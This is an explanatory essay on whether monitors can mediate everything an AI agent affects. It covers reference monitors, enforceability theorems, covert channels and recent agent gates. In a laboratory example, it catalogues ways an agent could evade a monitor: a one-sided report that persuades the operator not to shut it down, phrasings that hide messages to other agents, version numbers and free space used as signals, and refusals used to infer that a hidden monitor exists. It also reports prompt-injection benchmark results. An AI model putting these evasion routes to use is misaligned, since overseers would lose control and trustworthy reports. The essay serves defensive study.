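# Can a monitor stand between an AI agent and everything it affects? Complete mediation, human intermediaries and unmonitored channels

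## What does it mean for a monitor to be always invoked?

A reference monitor stands between programs and the things they use, such as files, devices and other programs, and checks each attempted use against a policy that defines which behaviour is allowed. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions, usually through software tools that send mail, run code or place orders. A monitor for an agent typically sits between the agent and its tools and allows or blocks each call.

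A monitor protects a system only if every relevant action passes through it, a requirement engineers call complete mediation. For a program that reads and writes memory, this has an exact meaning, and hardware can enforce it. An agent has more ways to affect the world. It can persuade its operator, the person with authority to approve, correct or shut it down. It can also hide information in a message that the monitor approves, set off consequences that arrive weeks later, or disturb the machine it runs on. Whether a monitor could cover these effects too depends on what "every action" includes, and the people who first asked for complete mediation meant something specific by it.

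### Anderson's reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the Air Force after a panel of security specialists spent seven months studying shared computers. Until then, military installations had kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everyone inside for the most secret information it held. That defence no longer worked once computers were shared, because an attacker could be a legitimate user who wrote and ran programs. The protection therefore had to move inside the machine, to whatever controlled how those programs ran.

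Anderson divides the system into subjects, which act (users and their programs), and objects, which subjects use (data, devices and other programs). An access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. If M(s, o) is the cell for subject s and object o, the monitor lets s perform operation r on o exactly when r is in M(s, o). The monitor can therefore decide only whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object.

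Anderson places three requirements on the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamperproof and small.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. Anderson had little faith in hired attackers as a substitute: when such a team finds no way in, the security of the system is simply unknown.

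A Honeywell computer of the period, the HIS 635, shows how hard it is to meet all three at once. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover a large body of code that acted on the user's behalf. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test attackers had already broken into it several times. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson applies the check to every program, including the operating system, and recommends that, for speed, hardware carry it out wherever users may write their own programs.

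Anderson also notes that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, the communication lines are secure and the hardware works. He thought existing techniques could meet most of these assumptions, and that hardware faults had rarely mattered for security.

### Complete mediation

Three years later, the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned "always invoked" into a general design rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and say it requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They also advise designers to be wary of saving time by remembering the result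 of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

They picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard can control access only if the door is the only way through the wall. The simplest real wall they describe is a descriptor register, a small piece of hardware that holds a base b, the lowest memory address a program may use, and a bound n, the number of locations it may use from there. Circuitry in the path to the memory checks every address A against the register and allows the reference only if b ≤ A < b + n. Only a privileged supervisor program can change b and n.

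This is a pure case of complete mediation. It works because the designers know every object (the memory locations) and every operation (load and store), and the check sits on the processor's only path to memory, so even a cleverly written hostile program cannot get around it.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge that they leave aside much that falls outside such a clean case. Their analysis concentrates on direct access. A program that may not read individual salaries but may ask a database for averages gets at the same information indirectly, and they concede that there seems to be no reason in principle to treat the two kinds of access differently. In another of their principles, they warn that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them. They also point out that "prevent all unauthorised use" is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would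 mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

"Every access" means every access the designers listed. Anderson's matrix and the guard at the door both start from known subjects, objects and operations, with hardware that forces each listed access through one monitor. If the designers left an access off the list, it would still happen even if the monitor checked every listed access correctly.

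### Who writes the list for an AI agent?

For an agent, the list is usually a set of messages or tools. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents built on language models. In its design, filters check each request for the user's personal data and each message that the working agent exchanges with outside services. This replaces "every access to every object" with every message in and out, which is sensible but narrower.

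In *Agenra* (2026), the monitor's core has machine-checked proofs, but the application's developers must describe the tools, their effects and the rules, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that they forgot to write. *Metis* (2026) points out that an agent can often produce the same effect with two tools that go through different checks, so a gate has to report which paths it covers. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) notes that an agent with its own credentials for an outside service can skip the gate and contact the service directly.

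Counting the paths from an agent to the system is difficult. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) builds the gate into the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. The first version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. The revision of July 2026 withdraws that figure and lists 59: 18 functions open to sandboxed agents, 20 tools and 21 system calls. Six of the system calls reach real resources without passing the gate. The revision also excludes leaks through the timing of tool calls from its scope. The revised claim is weaker but much more useful, because readers can't interpret "100% mediated" without knowing which paths were counted.

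*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these monitors. It runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks what crosses the machine's boundary, rather than checking calls to tools. A monitor on the tools would miss the actions of a script that the agent writes and runs itself, but at the boundary the script's file and network operations are checked in the same way as a tool call's. Checking adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is trivial compared with the model's own computing time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%.

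That is about as close to Anderson's gate as agent security has come, and it still rests on stated assumptions. Hempel and colleagues assume that the channels they mediate, which are files, network requests and the link to the user, are the only ones leading out of the agent. They treat the connection to the company that serves the model as internal to the agent, and assume that the company does not collude with an attacker. They also trust the host computer and the monitor itself. They exclude covert channels and any harm the agent does through the text of its answers alone, so what the user reads and believes is outside the monitor's scope.

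### Channels on and off the list

A **channel** is any path by which the agent's behaviour can change something outside it, whether or not anyone intended the path to exist. Computer security uses the word more narrowly. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, defines a channel as a path for transferring information within a system. The wider sense suits agents better because an agent can do damage without passing information to anyone.

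A **covert channel** carries information through something not meant to carry it. Lampson introduced the term in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), while studying how to stop a borrowed program from leaking its user's data. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) collects several rival definitions that followed. Under one of them, the information travels through "entities not normally viewed as data objects", which in Anderson's terms have no column in the matrix.

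In a **storage channel**, one party changes a shared stored state and another reads it. The guide gives an example from a system that forbids secret programs to send anything to unclassified ones. A secret program either leaves a file in a directory or keeps the directory empty. An unclassified program then tries to delete the directory, which works only if the directory is empty. The unclassified program learns one bit from whether it gets an error message. The policy allows every one of these requests, so the bit would get through even if a monitor checked them all.

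In a **timing channel**, the information lies in when something happens. For example, if two programs share a processor, one can signal the other by running or staying idle at agreed moments, and the other reads the signal by noticing whether it has to wait. According to the guide, there is no fundamental difference in theory between storage channels and timing channels, but it keeps both names for consistency with the 1985 criteria.

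The **capacity** of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry, in bits per use or per second. If a sender can choose among n signals and the receiver can always tell them apart, the capacity is log₂ n bits per use. Four signals therefore give two bits per use, or less if noise makes the receiver mistake one signal for another.

**Steganography** means hiding a message inside another that looks ordinary. The channel may well be one the monitor checks. For example, the monitor could read and approve an email without checking the second message hidden in it.

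### An agent in a laboratory

Suppose a small laboratory has put an AI agent in charge of its purchasing and cloud computing. The agent calls its tools through a monitor. Under the laboratory's policy, orders must go to approved suppliers and stay under a price limit, cloud jobs must fit a weekly budget, and messages may go only to listed addresses. Every Friday the agent writes a report to the operator, who can shut the agent down. The agent orders reagents and equipment from suppliers, whose staff read the notes on its orders. It shares a store of software packages with other agents, and it runs on a server that also runs other people's programs.

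Suppose further that the monitor is flawless. Nobody has tampered with it, it has no bugs, and it checks every tool call. The agent's influence still travels by at least six paths that the monitor does not see:

| Where | What the monitor checks | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The address on the weekly report | A one-sided account of the week persuades the operator to leave the agent running |
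| The text of the report | Forbidden content | The choice between equivalent phrasings spells out a message to another agent that reads the archive |
| A supplier's staff | Supplier, item and price | A note on the order talks a sales clerk into doing something for which the agent has no tool |
| Later consequences | The cost of a bulk order | The order empties the supplier's stock, and a nearby clinic runs short |
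| The package store | Permission to upload | The pattern of version numbers signals to other agents that use the store |
| The shared server | The cloud budget | Bursts of heavy computing slow down a neighbouring program, which can time the delays |

These paths escape the monitor for different reasons, and a better policy would help with some of them. The laboratory could forbid free-text notes on orders, or let the package store assign its own version numbers. The weekly report already goes through a gate, but the monitor has no way to judge its effect on the person who reads it. The load on the server is harder to address, since no tool call carries it and the monitor has nothing to check. The clinic's shortage begins with an order that the policy allowed and develops in places where the laboratory has no authority.

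The descriptor register had none of these problems because its designers controlled the only path to the memory. They could take that control for granted, but the laboratory has to ask, for each channel, whether a gate can exist and what it must assume for that gate to be the only way through.

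## What could a monitor enforce if it saw every action?

Even if the laboratory closed every gap in its list, so that everything the agent did appeared in the monitor's record before it took effect, the monitor still could not enforce some policies. It has to decide while the agent is running, when it has a record of the past but not of what the agent will do next or would have done if things had gone differently.

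### Schneider's theorem

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Schneider defined this limit exactly. He considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break the policy. These mechanisms include reference monitors and firewalls, but not compilers or theorem provers, because those analyse the program's text and can reason about all its possible runs.

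A run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Schneider lets a policy be any test that a program's whole set of possible runs either passes or fails, which is deliberately generous. Three facts about monitors then narrow it down:

1. A monitor watches one run at a time. The policy must therefore come down to a test P on single runs, and a program complies exactly when each of its runs passes P.
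2. A monitor cannot see the future. If the run so far, t, fails P, the monitor has to stop it, even if some continuation would have put things right, because the program might end at t. So once a run fails, every continuation of it must fail too.
3. A monitor has to act at some particular moment. If an infinite run fails P, some finite beginning of that run must already fail.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a **safety property**, meaning that any violation shows up at a definite point in a single run. Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

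Access control is a safety property, because the violation is the forbidden access itself. The laboratory's rule about approved suppliers is also a safety property. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" and "the agent eventually answers every email" are not, because the service or the answer may still come, however long the wait has been. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

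Schneider writes such rules as automata, simple machines that read the program's steps one by one and remember only their current state. His first example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file:

| Current state | Next step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Anything except FileRead | The step goes ahead and the state stays the same |
| No file read | FileRead | The step goes ahead and the state becomes "file read" |
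| File read | Anything except Send | The step goes ahead and the state stays the same |
| File read | Send | The automaton has no move, so the monitor halts the program |

The monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule, and it never has to interpret the messages. But the rule depends on a complete list, as Anderson's matrix does. Schneider warns that the definition of Send must include every way to send a message, even those deep inside the system. He also assumes that the monitor can halt the program.

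### Information flow depends on runs that never happened

A rule like "no Send after FileRead" is usually a proxy for a different aim, that outsiders should learn nothing about the file's contents. The standard formal version of that aim is **noninterference**, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see.

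Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it compactly. Let s₀ be the system's starting state, α a sequence of actions, and run(s₀, α) the state in which that sequence leaves the system. Let purge(α, v) be the same sequence after deleting every action by a party that must not influence the observer v. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a that v might take next,

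output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a).

The observer tries action a as an experiment, looks at the result, and should be unable to tell from it whether the other party was ever active.

Suppose the purchasing agent must not signal to a second agent that uses the laboratory's package store. The purchasing agent reads a confidential test result and uploads version 1.7 of a package. The second agent asks for the latest version number and gets 1.7. It would have gotten 1.6 if the purchasing agent had done nothing, so there is interference. To detect it, the monitor would need the answer from a run in which the purchasing agent did nothing, but the record covers only the run that took place.

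No test that checks one run at a time can separate programs that leak a secret from programs that don't. This is true even for programs with one secret bit and one public output bit, whose runs can be written as pairs (secret, output). A program that always prints 0 leaks nothing, so the test must accept its runs, (0, 0) and (1, 0). A program that always prints 1 also leaks nothing, so the test must accept (0, 1) and (1, 1). The test therefore accepts every possible run, including those of a program that prints the secret, (0, 0) and (1, 1), which leaks the whole bit.

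In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call policies on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, and point out that removing some of a system's possible runs can make it violate such a policy. Suppose a system is free to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs h and violates the policy. A monitor that halts runs also removes options, so it can create an information leak where there was none, although it can never break a safety property this way.

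In practice, monitors work around the theorem by enforcing a different policy. Schneider notes in a footnote that mechanisms said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, one that implies the absence of flow but is not equivalent to it. "No Send after FileRead" is such a policy, because a message sent before the agent reads the file can't carry the file's contents. The rule also stops the agent from reading a price list and then emailing a supplier. Schneider acknowledges that stricter policies can forbid acceptable runs, and that in the extreme case one could forbid every run.

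Designers can also prove noninterference before the system runs. Rushby's version of the "unwinding theorem" reduces the proof to conditions on single steps. Roughly, if a party is forbidden to influence an observer, its actions must leave the observer's view unchanged. States that look alike to the observer must also give the same outputs and still look alike after the same action is taken in each. Rushby extends the approach to policies in which one party may influence another only through a named intermediary. His example is an encryption controller, in which message bodies may reach the network only through the encryption device and headers only through a bypass.

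That is very close to a formal definition of complete mediation, in which the agent may influence the supplier only through the monitor. Proving it requires a full description of how each action changes the system's state, and we don't have one for an agent built on a language model, the operator or the supplier's staff. Goguen and Meseguer thought their method applied to manual systems as well as computers, but they assumed that the model includes everything users learn from the system, and they did not try to describe what users learn elsewhere.

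### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider also noticed that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule might say that nobody may wait more than 30 seconds for a shared printer. A violation occurs at a definite moment, when the thirty-first second begins, but no monitor can prevent it by stopping time. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program, since that would stop the count.

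*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this observation into the theory. It distinguishes **controllable actions**, which the monitor sees in advance and can prevent, from **only-observable actions**, such as a tick of the clock, which the monitor sees but cannot prevent. Similar divisions were already common in control theory and software testing, but Basin and colleagues knew of no earlier use in the study of policy enforcement.

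They illustrate the difference with two policies, both of which are safety properties. The login-delay policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The delivery-deadline policy requires a delivery within three time units after every request. Clock ticks and failures are only observable, while logins, requests and deliveries are controllable.

The monitor can enforce the login-delay policy because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins. It records the failure, counts the ticks and blocks logins until enough time has passed.

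The delivery-deadline policy isn't enforceable. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, because the delivery may come before the next tick. If none comes, that tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent it. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it prevents every run that breaks the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it never interrupts a run that complies. Refusing every request would be sound but not transparent, because it would block requests that someone would have met on time.

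They then prove exactly when a policy is enforceable. Three conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- Every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, and that beginning does not end in an only-observable action. In other words, the violation must become certain at an action the monitor could have blocked.
- A computer can always decide whether a finite run is the beginning of some compliant run.
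- A system that has done nothing yet complies.

If a policy is written as a finite automaton, designers can use an algorithm to check before deployment whether a monitor could enforce it. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take impractically long on large policies. No algorithm can settle the question in every case for policies written as pushdown automata, which add a stack that serves as unlimited memory.

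AI agents require a third class of action, the **unobserved action**, which never appears in the monitor's record. Basin and colleagues' theory has no such class, since every action in their model is visible. If two runs differ only in their unobserved actions, the monitor has the same record of both and must make the same decisions in both. So if one run complies with the policy and the other breaks it, any monitor, however sophisticated, will either let the violation through or interrupt the compliant run.

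| Class | Example in the laboratory | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The agent places an order through its purchasing tool | Block it |
| Only observable | A delivery arrives and the loading bay logs it | Record it and restrict what the agent does next |
| Unobserved | A burst of computing slows a neighbour's program | Nothing, unless a rule on visible actions happens to prevent it |

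An action's class depends on how people set up the system. A delivery that nobody logs is unobserved, but it becomes controllable if the driver needs a code from the monitor to unload. Moving actions up the table in this way is often a better use of effort than refining the policy, provided someone has found the action.

### Orders, deliveries and a stop command

The operator of the laboratory can issue a stop command. It should be only observable from the monitor's position, since a monitor that could block the operator's stop command would defeat the purpose of having one. Two policies sound almost alike:

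- **No order after a stop command.** This has the same form as Schneider's file-reading rule, with the stop command in place of FileRead and an order in place of Send. The violation is an order, orders are controllable, and the monitor can enforce the policy.
- **No delivery after a stop command.** This is a safety property too, because the violation happens at the moment of delivery. But suppose the supplier's van arrives whether or not the monitor approves.

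The run "order, stop, deliver" shows why the second policy fails the first of Basin and colleagues' conditions. After the order, the run complies with the policy and may continue to comply, since the goods could arrive before any stop command or the operator might never issue one. The same is true after the stop command, because the supplier might fail to deliver. The delivery breaks the policy, but by then the monitor can only record it. The violation therefore never becomes certain at an action that the monitor could have blocked.

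The laboratory can get the result it wants by enforcing a stricter rule. The monitor would allow only orders that the laboratory can cancel at any time before delivery, and would cancel every open order as soon as the stop command arrives. If the supplier honours cancellations at once, nothing arrives after the stop command. If a cancellation takes an hour to reach the driver, the monitor can guarantee only that nothing arrives more than an hour after the command.

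The rule refuses legitimate orders that nobody can cancel, such as custom-made reagents or express shipments. Suppose the agent wants to place 200 legitimate orders a month, 60 of them are of this kind, and a stop command would come between order and delivery for one order in a hundred. The rule refuses all 60 orders. On average, it prevents 0.6 unwanted deliveries and blocks 59.4 orders that would have caused no violation. In general, if n orders cannot be cancelled and a stop comes before delivery with probability p, the rule prevents pn violations and makes (1 − p)n needless refusals on average.

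That may well be a good trade for a hazardous chemical, but it would be silly for pipette tips. A sensible laboratory would therefore apply the rule only to some categories of goods and accept that a box of tips will occasionally arrive late. Even then, the rule governs only the delivery, not the order's effects on the supplier's other customers.

### Monitors that hold and insert actions

Enforcing the cancellation rule takes more than the monitor in Schneider's model can do. Halting the agent doesn't cancel anything, so the monitor has to issue cancellations itself.

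*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares two kinds of monitor that see every action. A truncation automaton can only accept an action or halt the program, while an *edit automaton* can also suppress actions and insert them on the program's behalf. An edit automaton can therefore signal to the program that a questionable action has happened while holding the action back. If later steps make the whole sequence acceptable, it releases everything it has held. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

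With this technique a monitor can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose the laboratory requires the agent to enter a reason in the accounts for every batch of orders, either before or after placing it. A batch without a reason isn't yet a violation, because the reason may still come, so a monitor that can only halt the agent has no right moment to do so. An edit automaton holds the batch until the agent enters the reason, so a batch that never gets a reason is never sent.

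Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can enforce every reasonable *renewal property*. A policy is reasonable if a computer can check whether any finite run complies and if doing nothing complies. It is a renewal property if an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. During a compliant run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the rule "close every file you open" is not if there are at least two files. A program could eventually close each file but always open the next one first, so the monitor might never reach a moment when all of them were closed.

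A monitor can pretend to perform an action only while it can supply a convincing result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that needs a reply. The monitor cannot hold the email back until it sees what the program does with the reply, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Delaying some actions also changes their meaning, and the monitor may lack the secret keys to perform others itself. An edit automaton still works on one run at a time, so it cannot enforce noninterference.

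Holding orders back wouldn't make the delivery policy enforceable either, because the operator may issue the stop command just after the monitor releases an order, however long the monitor held it.

### KAIROS: holding an agent's effects

KAIROS, the monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine, can release or refuse each effect that an AI agent tries to have on the outside world, or hold it and decide later. Hempel and colleagues argue that a monitor that can only release or refuse must often decide too soon, because a legitimate step and the first step of an attack can look exactly the same.

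In their example, an agent follows an outsider's guide to setting up a software project, which tells it to install a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. Many legitimate projects do this. The monitor lets the agent see the script as installed but keeps it out of the user's real files. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks that request under its policy and, on this evidence, discards the script too.

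The monitor holds different types of effects in different ways. It writes file changes to a separate copy that only the agent sees. If a network request would change something elsewhere, the monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the actual answer, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out, which is the same problem as with email. The monitor settles clear cases by applying a written policy based on where the values in an effect came from. A second language model or a human reviewer decides the deferred cases but cannot override the policy's refusals.

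If the assumptions about the boundary hold, a monitor can enforce three guarantees even against a hostile agent: every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside the boundary observes a refused effect. These guarantees do not ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure whether it does. Two of them are AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, and AutoDojo, in which an attacker keeps rewriting the planted instructions to get past the defence.

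| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, KAIROS | Tasks completed without attacks, undefended | Tasks completed without attacks, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version of the system refuses everything it cannot confirm the policy allows. On AgentDojo, it let through about as few attacks as the full system, with no detectable gain in security, but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, about half the full system's 85.1%.

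Deferral also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. When attacked on AgentDyn's tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of them with KAIROS and 55.5% without any defence, because later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The attacks that still got through on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the reviewing model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

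All of these benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected the monitor to simulated tool calls instead of the virtual machine's boundary. The results are good evidence about the monitor's decisions, but they do not test whether the boundary catches everything. The attacks also come from outsiders who plant instructions, and the method for tracing values assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise those values. If the agent does disguise them, only the three guarantees about the boundary still hold.

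### What a refusal tells the agent

When KAIROS refuses a held effect, it has to tell the agent, because the agent has been working as if the effect had happened and the monitor cannot erase the agent's memory. The notice often helps, since it includes an instruction to continue with the user's task. But by sending it, the monitor also gives the agent information.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) examines this problem in agents that use tools. An agent asks for a protected record, and the monitor correctly refuses. The agent receives none of the record's contents, but it may learn that the record exists and that someone considers it sensitive. If the agent later mentions this in a permitted message, a system that tracks only data returned by tools won't flag the message. Chinaei also cites evidence that advanced agents can infer from blocked actions alone that a hidden monitor is present.

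The definition of capacity limits how much the monitor's answers can leak. A monitor that answers only "allowed" or "refused" reveals at most one bit per request, or n bits over n requests. If each refusal gives one of three reasons, there are four possible answers and the limit rises to two bits per request. Vague refusals therefore leak less, but they leave an honest agent guessing about what to try instead.

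Chinaei's remedy is to record each refusal and treat the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In three hand-built attack scenarios, a monitor with this record and a more detailed history of the data blocked every attack, while a simpler monitor missed them all. Three scenarios, each built to isolate one feature of the design, are not much evidence. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block a harmless call merely because it comes after a refusal. He does not claim full noninterference, and considers complete tracking of such indirect flows impractical while the model's reasoning is opaque.

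How much an agent can learn from a refusal depends on what information the monitor used. Under "no Send after FileRead", the decision depends only on the agent's own earlier steps, so an agent that knows the rule can predict the refusal and learns nothing from it. Under "no order after a stop command", the decision depends on something the operator did. If the operator has not told the agent about the stop command, the first refused order may reveal it.

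## Can every channel be found before an agent uses it?

Engineers can put a gate on a channel only after someone has noticed it. The laboratory could control deliveries once its staff had thought of them. Version numbers and bursts of computing are ordinary parts of a system, so someone first has to realise that they could carry a message. Computer scientists have tried to make the search for such channels systematic since the early 1970s.

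### Lampson's confinement problem

In the problem Lampson posed in 1973, a *customer* wants to run a program (the *service*) on their confidential data, but the program belongs to someone else (its *owner*). For example, a taxpayer might give income figures to a program that calculates the tax due.

Operating systems could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not handed over. The service could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the service's owner. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Confining the service means running it so that it cannot leak, even if some programs that would not have leaked anything stop working as a result.

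A service with a memory can simply collect data and hand it over the next time its owner calls. Lampson therefore requires a confined program to be memoryless, which most systems of the time could easily enforce. He lists six more leaks:

| Leak | How the owner gets the data |
|---|---|
| Permanent file | The service writes the data into the owner's directory |
| Temporary file | The service creates a working file, as it is entitled to do, and lets the owner read it before the job ends |
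| Message | The service uses the system's own message facility to reach a program that the owner controls |
| Bill | The service encodes data in the charge, which the owner has to see |
| File locks | The service opens and closes a file, and the owner's program notices when the file is in use |
| System load | The service varies how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and the owner's program notices the machine speeding up or slowing down |

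File locks can serve as a channel even though they look harmless. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service needs only permission to read a file that the owner can write to, because the owner can tell whether the service has the file open by trying to write to it. With three such files, one carries the data and the other two let each side signal that it is ready for the next bit.

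The load channel is noisy because other programs also affect the machine's speed. But codes from information theory can still get data through reliably if the service has any effect on performance, however small.

Lampson then gives four rules for confinement:

- **Total isolation.** A confined program calls no other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because requests to the operating system count as calls, and a program makes some of them merely by sharing the processor.
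- **Transitivity.** If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it neither to leak nor to help others leak.
- **Masking.** The customer determines everything that the service puts into the bill, the system load and similar channels. Lampson compares this to a purchase order: the customer works out the charge from published terms, and the service may turn the job down.
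- **Enforcement.** The operating system makes the service's load match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can be expensive, and Lampson mentions limiting the channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative.

These rules work only if the operating system's designers list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was large but finite, but that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He listed the examples he could think of and treated the list as complete only for the sake of argument.

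Here the laboratory is the customer, the purchasing agent is the service, and the owner is anyone the agent might want to inform. The transitivity rule applies to the package store because the agent calls it, so the laboratory must either confine the store or have good reason to believe that it won't help agents pass messages. A supplier's sales clerk also counts as a called program, but nobody can confine the clerk.

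### A matrix for the package store

In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a more methodical way to search, the *shared resource matrix*. The analyst works through five steps:

1. List every attribute of every resource that two parties share. A file, for example, has contents, a name, a size and a lock.
2. List every operation that a party can perform.
3. Mark a cell R if the operation reveals something about the attribute, and M if it modifies the attribute.
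4. Add indirect reads. If operation X reads attribute A, and operation Y modifies A after reading attribute B, then X may also reveal B. Repeat until no new entries appear.
5. Examine every row that contains both an R and an M.

A row is a usable storage channel if the sender can perform an operation marked M, the receiver can perform one marked R, and the two can take turns. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits.

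Suppose the laboratory's package store has only three operations. *Upload* adds a package under a version number that the uploader chooses, provided there is enough free space. *Download* fetches the newest version of a package and adds one to its download counter. *List* displays version numbers and counters. The matrix looks like this, with an asterisk on the indirect reads from the fourth step:

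| Attribute | Upload | Download | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | R | R* |
| Version numbers | M | R | R |
| Download counters | – | M | R |
| Free space | R, M | R* | R* |

List can reveal free space indirectly, because it shows version numbers and an upload changes those only if there is room for it. Suppose another program uploads a new version of a package every night. The purchasing agent can fill the store so that the upload fails, and anyone who lists the packages the next morning will see that the new version is missing.

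The asterisk in the first row is a false alarm. Download reads the file's contents and modifies the counter, so according to the fourth step the counter may reveal the contents. But the counter goes up by one whatever the file contains.

Now suppose that the purchasing agent may use all three operations, while a second agent may only download and list. All four rows contain an R and an M, so the laboratory has to consider each:

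- *File contents* are the channel that the store exists to provide, and the monitor can inspect them.
- *Version numbers* let the purchasing agent signal to the second agent. The store could assign the numbers itself, though the second agent could still count the uploads.
- *Free space* carries signals in the same direction. The laboratory can close this channel by giving each program that uploads its own allowance.
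- *Download counters* work in the opposite direction. The second agent can signal to the purchasing agent through its choice of what to download. Hiding the counters from agents would close the channel.

The matrix shows that the second agent can send information, and finding this takes no special insight. Most administrators would miss it because they would describe the agent's access as read-only.

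### What the matrix guarantees

If the analyst's matrix includes every attribute and operation, and no direct entry is missing, every storage channel shows up as a row with both an R and an M. Suppose information travels from a sender to a receiver through the state of the store. The sender must have modified some attribute A₁. Perhaps another operation then read A₁ and modified A₂, and so on, until the receiver read the last attribute in the chain. The fourth step works backwards along this chain and marks the receiver's operation with an R in the row for A₁, which already has the sender's M.

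The condition is hard to meet. The matrix above has no row for folder names, although real package stores usually have folders, and it also omits upload times, error messages and the store's response time. The method has no step that would reveal these gaps to the analyst. Extracting the attributes from the program's source code would catch some of them, but source code doesn't describe the hardware or the people who use the system.

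People often argue that the search is hopeless because the problem is undecidable. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q to the end and then prints a secret. The new program leaks if and only if Q eventually stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program leaks could therefore also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved a related result in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). If programs can create new subjects and objects and pass on permissions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some subject could ever obtain a particular permission.

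These results are correct, but they have limited relevance to the laboratory because they rule out only a procedure that handles every possible program and never errs in either direction. They don't rule out a method that sometimes raises false alarms, and the matrix method always finishes because the table is finite. Engineers can also prove that a particular system has no leaks within a given model, or choose a design that makes the proof easy.

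A procedure that could decide every question about the system as described would not solve Lampson's problem either, because the main obstacle is that the description is incomplete. Like Kemmerer's method, the procedure would not reveal the missing row for folder names.

### How many paths do current gates cover?

Few developers of agent systems have published a count of the paths from agent to system. Son did so for Governed MCP after withdrawing the earlier claim of 123 mediated paths. A test program found that 43 of the 59 paths now listed pass through the gate:

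| Type of path | Total | Gated | Read-only | Touches no protected resource | Reaches a resource ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
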